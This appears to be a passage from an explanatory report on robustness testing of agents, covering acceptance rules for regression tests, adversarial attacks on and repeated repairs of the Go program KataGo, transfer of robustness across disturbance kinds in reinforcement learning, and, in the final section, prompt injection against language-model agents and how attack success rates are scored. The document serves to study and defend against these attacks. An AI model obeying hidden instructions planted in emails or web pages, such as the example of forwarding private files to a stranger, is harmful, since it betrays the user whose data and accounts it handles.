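*AgentAssay* (2026) describes regression tests for agents that behave differently from run to run. Under its acceptance rule, the new version fails if its pass rate has dropped significantly and by at least a chosen amount $\delta$. It passes if the drop is not significant and the test had enough runs to detect a drop of $\delta$. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Requiring enough runs stops a developer from passing a bad agent by testing it very little. Oddly, a significant drop smaller than $\delta$ counts as inconclusive, however many runs the developer adds.

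A limit on the average drop still allows serious regressions on individual cases. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for approving AI agents in companies, therefore keeps every repaired failure in the test set permanently. It runs each case three to five times, and cases that test safety rules must pass every run. An agent that fails a case 20% of the time has an 80% chance of passing one run but only about a 33% chance of passing five in a row.

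A ban on all regressions would be too strict for most agents. Every version of the walking robot had at least 9 new failures, and some of these may be no worse than the failures they replaced. A developer could allow a few new failures on ordinary terrain and none where a failure would injure someone.

For the walking robot, a reasonable rule might require three things:

- In each of five retraining runs with different seeds, a fuzzer that supplied no training data finds at least 20% fewer crashes in the same number of tests.
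- On 18,000 held-out terrains, the confidence interval for the change in failure rate excludes a rise of more than 0.2 percentage points.
- The robot passes every safety-critical case in five repeated runs.

The thresholds are only examples and should depend on how much harm a fall would do.

The rule should also specify when to stop testing. If a developer runs 50 trials, sees a disappointing result and adds more until the result looks better, the usual error rates no longer apply. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test that lets developers check results during testing and stop early when the difference is clear. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than comparable methods. This is most useful on physical robots, where a team may be able to run only 50 trials.

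US medical device rules already use acceptance criteria set in advance. Under the FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer of an AI device can submit a plan that describes how it will train and test future updates. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, the manufacturer can then release the listed updates without a new submission, but an update that can't meet the plan's acceptance criteria needs one.

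## Repeat the cycle: attack and defence in Go

A repaired agent can satisfy an acceptance rule like this and still lose to a fresh adversary trained against it after the repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) used fresh adversaries to test repairs to programs that play the board game Go in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one experiment, they alternated between attack and repair for nine rounds. The retrained programs learned to beat almost every old attack, but new adversaries kept beating them.

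### Why Go should be easy to defend

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Tseng and colleagues worked with KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human in ordinary games.

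Go favours the defender in other ways too. An adversary can attack only by choosing from a limited number of legal moves each turn. One player's gain is the other's loss, so learning to play well against an adversary shouldn't require giving up strength in ordinary games, whereas other tasks may involve such a trade-off. KataGo's developer also knew exactly which weakness to repair.

### The cyclic attack

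Wang, Gleave and colleagues found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that an adversary can beat KataGo by leading it to form a ring of stones. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. Once KataGo's stones have joined into a ring, the adversary gradually encloses the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and the adversary captures the whole ring. In one game on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo had loosely surrounded the inner group by about move 98. It could still have saved the ring at move 210, but lost it at move 217.

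A human can avoid the trap by capturing the small group inside the ring first, which is easy because that group has few empty points around it. The adversary is otherwise a weak player, and amateurs beat it.

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses the network to look ahead and evaluate possible continuations. The number of *visits* is roughly the number of positions it evaluates before each move. With 1 visit, KataGo relies on the network's initial output. The December 2023 version needs only about 64 visits per move to play better than the best humans. More visits make it stronger but take more computing time.

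Searching further did not solve the problem. The original adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million.

Tseng and colleagues trained their adversaries with the same method. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. It can't see the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it can submit any position and use the network's output to predict KataGo's replies. Training starts against a KataGo with very few visits. When the adversary wins often enough, usually 75% of games, the number of visits doubles.

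### Train from known positions

KataGo learns by playing against itself. In December 2022 its developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of these games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. He later added positions that Go players had found online, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Starting games from chosen positions is a form of the restart method described earlier.

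The retrained KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against it, and the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They report that this took 8% of the compute used for the defence, but don't state how many visits KataGo had. Their detailed results show lower win rates at 4,096 visits, with new cyclic adversaries winning 65% of games against the December 2023 version and 75% against the May 2024 version.

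They also found a weakness they call the *gift attack*. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then needs to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of adversary stones that should have died survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above 1,024 visits.

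Training this adversary also revealed a problem with the test. At one point, 59% of its training games reached the 900-move limit, when the program scored the unfinished board. The researchers worried that the adversary was learning to stall in positions that it would lose if play continued. They began counting these games as losses, which reduced their share to 22%, and later as worse than ordinary losses, which reduced it to zero. A tester should check that a new adversary wins because of the agent's mistakes rather than a scoring rule.

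In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had dropped from 91% to 0% in 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. But another cyclic adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring, won 56% of games against the May version even at 65,536 visits. A tester who replayed only the two attacks used in training would have missed this weakness.

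### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method needs people to collect positions. Tseng and colleagues automated the process by alternately training KataGo and its adversary, a practical approximation of the max-min objective introduced earlier. They started with the June 2022 version of KataGo, which had no defence, and the original cyclic adversary.

In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It learned from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so games against the adversary supplied about 10% of the data. In preliminary experiments, a share of 20% or more often made KataGo much weaker at ordinary Go, and 5% or less slowed its progress in learning to resist the attack. When KataGo's results stopped improving, the researchers froze that version and trained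 the adversary further against it.

KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each adversary at 256 visits. With enough search, it also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably in part because its training data still included games from every previous round. However, it rarely reached a 100% win rate, and it remained easy to beat when it used very few visits.

After the ninth repair, the researchers trained the adversary once more. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. This adversary had developed alongside KataGo through all nine rounds, so they also trained two adversaries that had never played against the intermediate versions. One started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It still learned a cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. The researchers named it the atari adversary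 because it leaves many of its stones in "atari", where KataGo could capture them on the next move.

The other new adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits. It passes on its first few turns. KataGo could end the game and win by passing in reply, but one of its settings prevents this. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, changing that setting defeats this adversary, but the researchers expect that training with the changed setting would have produced a different one.

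The gift adversary and these two new ones still won between 55% and 91% of games when the researchers cut the adversaries' search from 600 visits to 64 and kept KataGo's at 512. This suggests that the adversaries did not win the earlier games just by searching more than KataGo.

The repairs also made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original won 66% of games against the version repaired nine times. The repaired version was still far stronger than any human.

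### Removing a weakness or raising its price

The table lists the main attacks and the compute each one used. A GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for one day. Each adversary's total includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from, and the percentage is that total as a share of the compute used to train the agent.

| Version of KataGo | Adversary | Cost in GPU-days | Adversary's win rate |
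|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 2,223 (10%) | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 3,378 (13%) | 47% at 4,096 |
| December 2023 | Gift | 1,865 (6%) | 91% at 512 |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,476 (13%) | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 3,671 (9%) | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine repairs | Ninth-round adversary | 7,337 (26%) | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 |
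| After nine repairs | Atari | 1,401 (5%) | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine repairs | Passing | 2,434 (9%) | 91% at 512, 5% at 4,096 |

A weakness is removed only if no adversary can exploit it, however long the adversary trains. Tseng and colleagues propose a practical standard called *human robustness*. A Go program meets it if a person of ordinary skill could not briefly take over at any point in a game and reliably turn a loss into a win. None of the repaired versions met this standard, because even an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring.

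A repair can also leave the weakness in place but make it more expensive to exploit. The price is the least compute that can produce a successful adversary:

$$C_q(\pi) = \min_{\nu}\,\big\{K(\nu) : \Pr[\nu \text{ beats } \pi] \ge q\big\}$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the compute needed to train adversary $\nu$, and $q$ is the win rate that counts as success. The adversary may not use more compute per move than the agent $\pi$. For $q = 0.5$, the minimum compute needed to train a successful adversary can't exceed the compute used to train the agent, because a copy of the agent would win half the games.

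Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so an experiment gives only an upper limit on the compute needed to beat an agent. The large-ring adversary needed only 293 GPU-days of further training to beat the May 2024 KataGo, while the adversary for the December version had needed 1,098. At 65,536 visits, the large-ring adversary also won 35% of its games against the December version, compared with 27% for the other adversary. Attacking the December version therefore took less compute than the first result suggested.

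Nine rounds of repair seem to have increased the compute needed to beat KataGo at high visits. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train and won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. After the repairs, an adversary trained with more than three times as much compute won 59%, and two adversaries trained without the intermediate versions won only 4% and 5%. The repairs gave no such protection at low visits. The atari adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, which is less training than the original adversary needed to learn to beat the unrepaired program.

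The atari adversary may not have reached its limit at 4%. Its progress had stalled, but the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits. The repaired KataGo can still lose to the ninth-round adversary at 65,536 visits, even though that adversary trained against at most 512.

Whether an attack seems to need little compute also depends on the comparison. Training the atari adversary took 5% as much compute as the repaired agent's total training, but most of that total went into teaching KataGo to play Go. The nine repairs took 282 GPU-days, and training the new adversaries for them took another 4,109. The atari adversary took about a third as much compute as this 4,391 GPU-day defence. Over all nine rounds, including the final attack, training the adversary took 18 times as much compute as retraining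 KataGo.

Once someone has found an attack, others can use it without repeating the search. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversaries' games and then played the attacks himself without a computer's help. He needed more than 20 attempts to copy the retrained cyclic attack against the December 2023 KataGo at 512 visits. With the large-ring attack, he won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. He could copy the gift attack only at 1 visit. An attack can also work against a version of KataGo that the adversary never trained against. The ninth-round adversary won 36% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits.

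Making attacks harder to find can still protect a program against opponents with limited resources, as long as nobody publishes a working attack. More search also gives some protection. Going from 512 to 4,096 visits takes about eight times as much computing per move and nearly stops the atari adversary. But a further sixteenfold increase only reduced the ninth-round adversary's win rate from 59% to 42%.

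### A different kind of network

KataGo's weakness may have come from its *convolutional* network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board and might therefore fail to recognise a large ring. Several other strong Go programs with the same weakness also use, or probably use, convolutional networks. A *vision transformer* can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with one, using only self-play. They estimated that it was slightly stronger than the best human players at 65,536 visits, and a version at that setting won two of three games against professionals.

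The original adversary beat this program in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. It also beat a convolutional program that the researchers had trained in a similar way, so the weakness it exploited was not peculiar to transformers.

A small experiment links the mistake to the ring itself. On an 11×11 board, the researchers set up a ring position that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was about right. At 2,048 visits, the transformer also judged the original position correctly. Swapping one stone to break the ring is the kind of test suggested earlier for a walking robot's falls.

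These results rule out convolution as a necessary cause, but a much deeper transformer or another design might still help. The adversary's full training took more than four times as much compute as the transformer's, and the further training alone took 73% as much.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found that a network alternating convolutional and transformer layers reduced the problem. On 24 recorded games from the original cyclic adversary, it cut what they call the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%. The adversary's moves in these games are fixed, so the result is comparable to KataGo's success against old attacks, not to a test against a new adversary.

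### Why the repairs did not generalise

Tseng and colleagues suggest that KataGo generalised poorly from the attacks used in training. The adversaries in the nine rounds all used rings but varied the ring's size and position and the stones inside it. One built a very large inner group, and the last used a small diamond. A person who could beat one version would almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo had to learn each new variation.

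KataGo's training against cyclic attacks shows signs of limited generalisation to new ones. When Wu added the second set of cyclic positions in 2024, KataGo learned to resist that attack faster than it had the first. The adversary that beat the December 2023 version nearly always built the same inner shape, which suggests that earlier training had already made some other shapes ineffective.

The researchers also suspect that training lacked variety. In self-play, KataGo's opponent has the same weaknesses, so it is unlikely to attack a ring that both wrongly evaluate as safe. The nine rounds added only one adversary at a time, each trained from the one before, so KataGo trained against many variations on one idea and never against the gift attack.

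Training against many independently developed adversaries should gradually make new ones less successful if variety is the main problem, but each new variation may keep working if KataGo can't learn the general idea of a ring. Results from nine closely related adversaries aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Training 100 adversaries, each with as much compute as the atari adversary, would take about 140,000 GPU-days, more than three times the compute used for all of KataGo's training up to May 2024. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend finding ways to train varied adversaries with less compute. They also suggest training methods that use a population of different opponents, and defences that keep updating while an adversary is learning to attack.

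Adding positions to training has worked for a narrower problem. Early versions of KataGo misplayed a difficult opening sequence called the Flying Dagger, and its developer corrected this by adding positions from the sequence. The researchers' transformer, which trained without those positions, lost to a professional who played the Flying Dagger. The method may have worked better for this problem because an opening follows a fairly limited set of moves, while an adversary can build a ring in a huge number of ways.

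### KataGo in 2026

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo has changed since. According to KataGo's training site, the first official release to support transformers came out on 29 July 2026. The project began moving its self-play to transformers in late August, and its strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer.

KataGo is still very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1, but he started each game with a two-stone advantage. In the deciding game he had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, as 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

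The move to transformers may have made cyclic attacks harder, as the mixed design did, but the 2024 experiment is good reason not to assume it removed the weakness. KataGo's published ratings can't show whether it did, because they come only from games between KataGo networks, which are unlikely to exploit a mistake they all share. A direct test would be to train the existing adversaries further against the new network, at both low and high visits.

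## Check whether robustness carries over to other kinds of disturbance

The Go adversaries differed in many ways, but all of them could attack only through legal moves. A robot or a grid controller faces more kinds of disturbance, because its sensors can give false readings, its motors can weaken and its surroundings can change. A developer who has retrained an agent on false sensor readings needs to know whether it also handles a weak motor better.

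### Strength, method and kind

A repair can carry over to disturbances that differ in strength, in how they are produced, or in kind. Suppose a developer used a greedy attack to compute small errors in a drone's position reading, then retrained the drone on them.

| What changes in the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Strength | The same attack makes errors three times as large |
| Method | A learned adversary makes errors of the same size |
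| Kind | The readings are accurate, but one motor delivers too little thrust |

Robustness may not carry over even when only the attack's strength changes. Schott and colleagues found that agents trained at one constant attack strength did poorly against much weaker or much stronger attacks. Agents trained at random strengths handled a wider range.

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* tested the voltage controllers described earlier against attack methods they were not trained on. The controller trained with the 20-step PGD attack also withstood the one-step FGSM attack, but it made about 40% more switching operations per step under FGSM, and the extra switching could wear out equipment. The controller trained with FGSM made 5% fewer switches under PGD and did not fully compensate for the stronger attack. PGD is a refined version of FGSM, so this is a fairly easy test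 of whether robustness carries over to another method.

### Six defences against three attacks

In a harder test across attack methods, Andam and colleagues trained agents for three simulated robots with six defences, then trained three types of new adversary against each finished agent. An SA-RL adversary learns which false observation to show the agent. A PA-AD adversary learns which bad action to push the agent towards, then computes a false observation to produce it. A Robust Sarsa adversary learns to estimate the long-term value of the agent's actions and uses that estimate to choose harmful observations.

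Two of the defences use adversarial training. SA-ATLA trains the agent against an SA-RL adversary, and PA-ATLA trains it against a PA-AD adversary. The table gives each agent's return against the most harmful adversary of each type, with the type it trained against in bold.

| Robot and defence | Undisturbed | SA-RL | PA-AD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, SA-ATLA | 5,401 | **343** | 447 | 974 |
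| HalfCheetah, PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | **2,115** | 2,577 |
| Hopper, SA-ATLA | 3,261 | **1,452** | 896 | 869 |
| Hopper, PA-ATLA | 3,106 | 772 | **856** | 615 |
| Walker2d, SA-ATLA | 6,132 | **379** | 418 | 222 |
| Walker2d, PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 4,701 | **3,737** | 1,624 |

Only the Hopper agents did best against the type of adversary used in their training. Robust Sarsa, which was new to both defences, did the most harm in four of the six rows. More attempts usually produce a stronger adversary, but Robust Sarsa had only 432 adversaries per agent, compared with 600 for SA-RL and 1,296 for PA-AD. The PA-ATLA agent for Walker2d kept 65% of its undisturbed return against the type used in its training and 28% against Robust Sarsa.

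The other four defences add a term to the training objective that rewards robustness to small shifts in the policy's observations. They do not train on attacks, so their policies had not encountered any of the three attacks before. The next table gives the undisturbed return and then the return under the worst attack of any type.

| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
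| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

Advis, the method Andam and colleagues propose, had the best worst-case return on every robot. Without disturbances, its return was 16% to 28% below that of the best of the six defences. It is unclear how much return the protection sacrifices, because the comparison doesn't include an undefended agent. Radial lost less than 1% of its return on HalfCheetah but 83% on Walker2d, so a defence that works on one robot may fail on another.

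These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Andam and colleagues used the full set of attacks to choose the settings for each defence, even though the agents hadn't trained on those attacks. The attacks also all alter observations, so the experiment didn't test how the agents would cope with a weak motor.

### Correlations between kinds of disturbance

Li and colleagues compared different kinds of disturbance in 18 tasks in which cooperating agents control robot hands, drones, traffic or grid voltage. They report training 3,060 policies, using 34 configurations and five random seeds for each task. They tested each policy 27 times: once undisturbed, 13 times with a disturbance present and 13 times to measure recovery, for a total of 82,620 experiments.

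Six of the 13 disturbances affect observations and six affect actions. In both groups, the disturbance is random, greedy or learned, and is either small and applied to every agent or larger and applied to a single agent. The last disturbance changes the environment. The test draws 50 sets of parameters, such as obstacle size or power demand, and keeps the worst result.

Rewards in a traffic task and a drone task have different scales, so Li and colleagues subtracted each task's mean reward and divided by its standard deviation. They then calculated the correlation between every two disturbances:

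$$r_{uv} = \frac{\sum_i (z_{iu}-\bar z_u)(z_{iv}-\bar z_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (z_{iu}-\bar z_u)^2 \sum_i (z_{iv}-\bar z_v)^2}}$$

Here $z_{iu}$ is the standardised reward of policy $i$ under disturbance $u$, and $\bar z_u$ is its average over all policies. If the policies that do well under false readings also do well under faulty actions, $r_{uv}$ is close to 1. It is close to 0 if performance under one is unrelated to performance under the other.

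Scores were significantly less correlated between disturbances of different kinds (to observations, actions or the environment) than between disturbances of the same kind. Scores with one agent disturbed were also only weakly related to scores with all agents disturbed. Both results held for recovery as well as for robustness. A developer therefore can't assume that the policy that copes best with false readings will cope well with faulty actions, or that a team that tolerates slight noise in every agent will tolerate one badly disturbed member.

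Li and colleagues call the kinds of disturbance "uncorrelated", which is a stronger claim than their test supports. The test compares average correlations between groups, and one group's average can be lower than another's without being near zero. The reported p-values may also be too low. The published degrees of freedom for the comparison of kinds imply 156 correlations, but 13 disturbances form only 78 pairs, so each pair seems to have been counted twice. Counting each pair once would leave the difference between kinds significant, with p around 0.01 for robustness. If the same doubling affected the comparison between one agent and all agents, correcting it would raise the p-values to roughly 0.15 for robustness and 0.07 for recovery, and neither would be significant.

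The choice of algorithm may partly explain the weak relation. MADDPG, one of the three training algorithms, produced policies that handled disturbed actions better, while the other two did better with disturbed observations. Pooling policies with opposite strengths lowers the correlation, even if the two abilities are correlated within each algorithm. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's strength to the noise it adds to the agents' actions throughout training, which gives its policies practice with that kind of disturbance. This suggests that training with one kind of disturbance may not prepare policies for others.

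The division into kinds of disturbance is also imperfect. In the voltage tasks, the environment parameters include a bias in the agents' actions, which should make the two kinds look more alike. In the drone tasks, they include the penalty for a collision, which may change the score without making the flight harder.

### Ordinary skill can look like robustness

Policies that performed well without disturbances also tended to perform well under mild ones. For changes to the environment, performance without disturbances had a correlation above 0.88 with robustness and above 0.95 with recovery. The relationship weakened steadily as disturbances became more severe. Better ordinary training may therefore protect against slight sensor noise as well as a special defence does, but severe disturbances need to be addressed separately.

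Ordinary skill can also make robustness seem to carry over when it doesn't. A policy that never learned to fly will score badly under every disturbance, which raises all the correlations. A partial correlation removes this effect:

$$r_{uv\cdot 0} = \frac{r_{uv} - r_{u0}\,r_{v0}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{u0}^2)(1-r_{v0}^2)}}$$

where $r_{u0}$ is the correlation between reward under disturbance $u$ and undisturbed reward. Suppose two disturbances correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.75 with ordinary performance. The partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.5625) / 0.4375, or about 0.09, so almost all of the apparent relation comes from ordinary skill.

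The study gives only indirect evidence about repair, because it compares policies trained with different settings and doesn't retrain any policy on its failures. Retraining could raise every policy's score by 10 points under both false readings and faulty actions without changing the correlation between the two scores.

### What happens after training on one kind

Li and colleagues cite two earlier methods that bear on training more directly. Policies trained with EIR-MAPPO to withstand disturbed actions remained vulnerable to disturbed observations. Teams trained with M3DDPG against small disturbances to all members failed when a large disturbance hit one member. This test changed both the strength of the disturbance and the number of agents affected, so either change could explain the failure.

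Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked agents in the strategy game StarCraft II with bystanders, which take no side in the battle but whose presence misleads the agents that are fighting. On one map, retraining a team against three fixed adversaries raised its win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered its win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. The retraining had not converged, so a longer run or more games without an attack might have reduced this drop.

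On a simpler map, Peng and colleagues tested PATROL, an existing adversarial-training defence for two-player games. The defended agent won 82% of games against the original attack, but only 38% after they retrained the adversaries and changed their number. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the change in number. The retraining could explain much of it, as it did in Go.

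They also tried CAMP, a defence designed for attacks that tamper with an agent's inputs, but it gave almost no protection against the bystanders. On the simpler map, the agent won every game without an attack and 6% of games with one. At a simulated road junction, its success rate fell from 82% to 44%, close to the 40% reduction they report for an undefended agent.

Robot policies show a similar gap. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language-action models under 17 disturbances to observations, actions, the environment and instructions. BYOVLA, a defence that finds and replaces distracting parts of the camera image while the robot runs, improved success by an average of 4.0% under visual disturbances and by 0.0% under the others. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because BYOVLA leaves the policy unchanged and had no obvious way to help with a faulty arm movement.

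Guo and colleagues' method trains the policy to withstand disturbances to its inputs and actions, repeatedly selecting whichever disturbance currently does the most harm. The trained policy's success rate across all 17 disturbances was 12.6 percentage points higher than the original π0 model's. This supports including many kinds of disturbance in training, but it doesn't show that robustness to one kind produces robustness to another.

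Some evidence suggests that training against one disturbance also helps with closely related ones. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that training robots against adversarial forces also helped them cope with changes in friction and mass. *ASGARD* (2026) describes a drone controller trained on attacks that altered only its pitch command. When attacks altered its roll, thrust or gain instead, it completed 77% of missions and crashed in 7%. An earlier controller with the same training, ARMOR, completed 49% and crashed in 35%. The choice of method can therefore greatly affect how far training carries over, although all of the drone attacks altered actions.

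### Why it may or may not carry over

Robustness is most likely to carry over when several failures share a cause, such as a grid agent running a line too close to its limit. A push and a heavier body both make a robot move differently than usual in response to the same commands, so practice at correcting for one may help with the other.

Wider experience can also help robustness carry over. Any disturbance can leave a robot tilted or off course, and a policy that has practised recovering from such positions may be able to recover whatever the cause. The evidence from Li and colleagues is discouraging, though, because recovery scores differed between kinds of disturbance at least as clearly as robustness scores did.

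A third possible reason is that training makes the policy smoother, meaning that small changes in its input cause only small changes in its actions. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give this idea a mathematical form. They show that

$$\zeta(\pi) \ge \eta(\pi) - \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,(1-M)$$

Here $\zeta$ is the expected return over all environments, $\eta$ is the expected return over the training environments, $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, and $M$ is the probability that a randomly drawn environment belongs to the training set. The paper then derives a lower limit for $\eta$ that rises when the policy acts the same way in situations that differ only in irrelevant details, such as the background colour.

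The guarantee is weak when training leaves out a large share of environments. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, returns lie between −100 and 100. The guaranteed return is 20 points below the training return if the training set covers 90% of environments, and 100 points below if it covers half. With half covered, even a perfect training return of 100 guarantees only 0.

Smoothness also helps only when the right action stays the same. A drone should ignore a false reading that it is tilting but react at once if a gust really tilts it. Training on false readings may make the policy less responsive to sudden changes, which could slow its correction of a real tilt. Because the two disturbances produce similar observations, better performance on one can mean worse performance on the other unless the drone has another sensor to tell them apart.

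Other disturbances affect different parts of the policy's task, so a policy can learn to filter out camera noise without learning anything about a weak motor. Guo and colleagues found that their robots were most fragile when their actions were disturbed. Adding noise of 2.5% of the permitted range to the actions cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and 5% made it fail completely. They suggest that a policy trained only on recorded demonstrations has little practice at correcting mistakes, so one wrong movement leads to unfamiliar positions and further errors.

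### Leave one kind out

The most direct check is to retrain the agent on all but one kind of disturbance, then test it on the one left out. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a set of more than 60 simulated tasks, provides most of what this test needs. It can disturb observations, actions and the environment, at random or through an adversary, at different strengths and intervals, and in combination.

The developer makes five versions of the agent, each with the same amount of extra training. One is trained only on ordinary operation, one is trained on all three kinds of disturbance, and the other three each leave out a different kind. The scores in this table are invented, and bold marks the kind left out.

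| Disturbances used in retraining | Observation test | Action test | Environment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Actions and environment | **56** | 68 | 76 |
| Observations and environment | 78 | **40** | 77 |
| Observations and actions | 79 | 69 | **72** |
| All three | 80 | 70 | 76 |

For each kind $k$, the share of the benefit that carries over is

$$T_k = \frac{J_k(\pi_{-k}) - J_k(\pi_{\text{none}})}{J_k(\pi_{\text{all}}) - J_k(\pi_{\text{none}})}$$

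where $J_k$ is the score under kind $k$, and $\pi_{-k}$ is the version that never practised with it. In the example, $T$ is 6/30 = 0.2 for observations, 0 for actions and 12/16 = 0.75 for the environment. Practice with false readings and faulty actions thus gives three-quarters of the possible gain in changed environments, but nothing except practice with faulty actions helps with faulty actions. A negative value would mean that the other training did harm. If the bottom of the fraction is close to zero, the developer should report the scores alone, because small random differences would swing the ratio.

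The strengths of different kinds of disturbance need to be matched, since 5% noise in a camera image and 5% noise in a movement are not equally difficult. One solution is to set three strengths for each kind so that each reduces the original agent's return by a chosen share, say 10%, 30% and 60%. With three kinds, three strengths, and both random and adversarial forms, each agent needs 18 disturbed tests and one undisturbed test. Five versions of the agent with five random seeds each require 25 retraining runs and 475 tests, 225 of which need a new adversary.

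The kind of disturbance left out of training should not reach the agent in another form. For example, the software can represent a motor that delivers 20% less force as a disturbed action or as a changed robot, so the developer has to remove both from training. The developer also must not use the omitted kind to choose settings or decide when to stop training.

Combined disturbances are worth testing separately. *ARMOR* (2025) reports that its drone controller coped with unfamiliar attacks on single sensors but generalised poorly to simultaneous attacks on several sensors, because the effects compounded.

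After the experiment, the developer would normally release the version trained on all three kinds of disturbance. The scores on the omitted kinds give a rough idea of how that version might cope with a disturbance nobody thought to include. But three kinds are a small sample, and a new disturbance may differ from them more than they differ from each other.

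## Apply the cycle to language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents have to expect disturbances they did not think of, because anyone who can send an email or publish a web page can create a new one.

### Disturbances made of text

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides an instruction in content that an agent will read during a task. For example, a user might ask for a summary of unread email, and one of the messages might tell the agent to forward private files to a stranger. Attackers can also use attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and forum posts, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes how the company protects its browser agent.

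Other disturbances don't involve an attacker. A search tool may return an error, or a user may word a familiar request in a new way. Rewording should not change what the agent does, so a developer can train it to treat both versions alike. Hidden instructions are harder to handle because the agent can't ignore the text that contains them. To summarise an email, it has to read the whole message and use the contents as information without following any instructions in them. A grid controller doesn't have this problem because its readings are numbers, which never look like instructions.

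### Scoring success, harm and recovery

Success is the share of tasks the agent completes. For failing tools and reworded tasks, a tester can divide the agent's success with the disturbance by its success without it, as Rabanser and colleagues do.

The usual measure of harm is the *attack success rate*, or how often the agent carries out the injected instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September and since followed by Fable 5.2, gives this rate in two forms. If an adversary makes $k$ attempts in each of $n$ scenarios, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 when attempt $j$ in scenario $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, they are

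$$A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} x_{ij}, \qquad A_{\text{scenario}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j x_{ij}$$

In one set of coding tests, an adversary made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Claude Opus 5 followed the injected instruction in 2.68% of attempts, or about 214 of 8,000, but at least one attempt succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios. The number of scenarios with at least one success matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

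An agent that refuses to open any email has an attack success rate of zero but cannot complete tasks that require reading email. A tester should therefore also count the episodes in which the agent finishes the user's task and ignores the hidden instruction.

A tester can score recovery from a tool error by checking whether the agent finds another way to finish, how many extra steps that takes, and whether it tells the user when it can't finish. Recovery from a successful injection is often impossible. Anthropic uses a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that consists of attempts to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. The agent might still notice its mistake and stop, so the number of harmful actions it takes before stopping is worth recording. Anthropic's injection results don't include that number.

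### An adversary that rehearses its attacks

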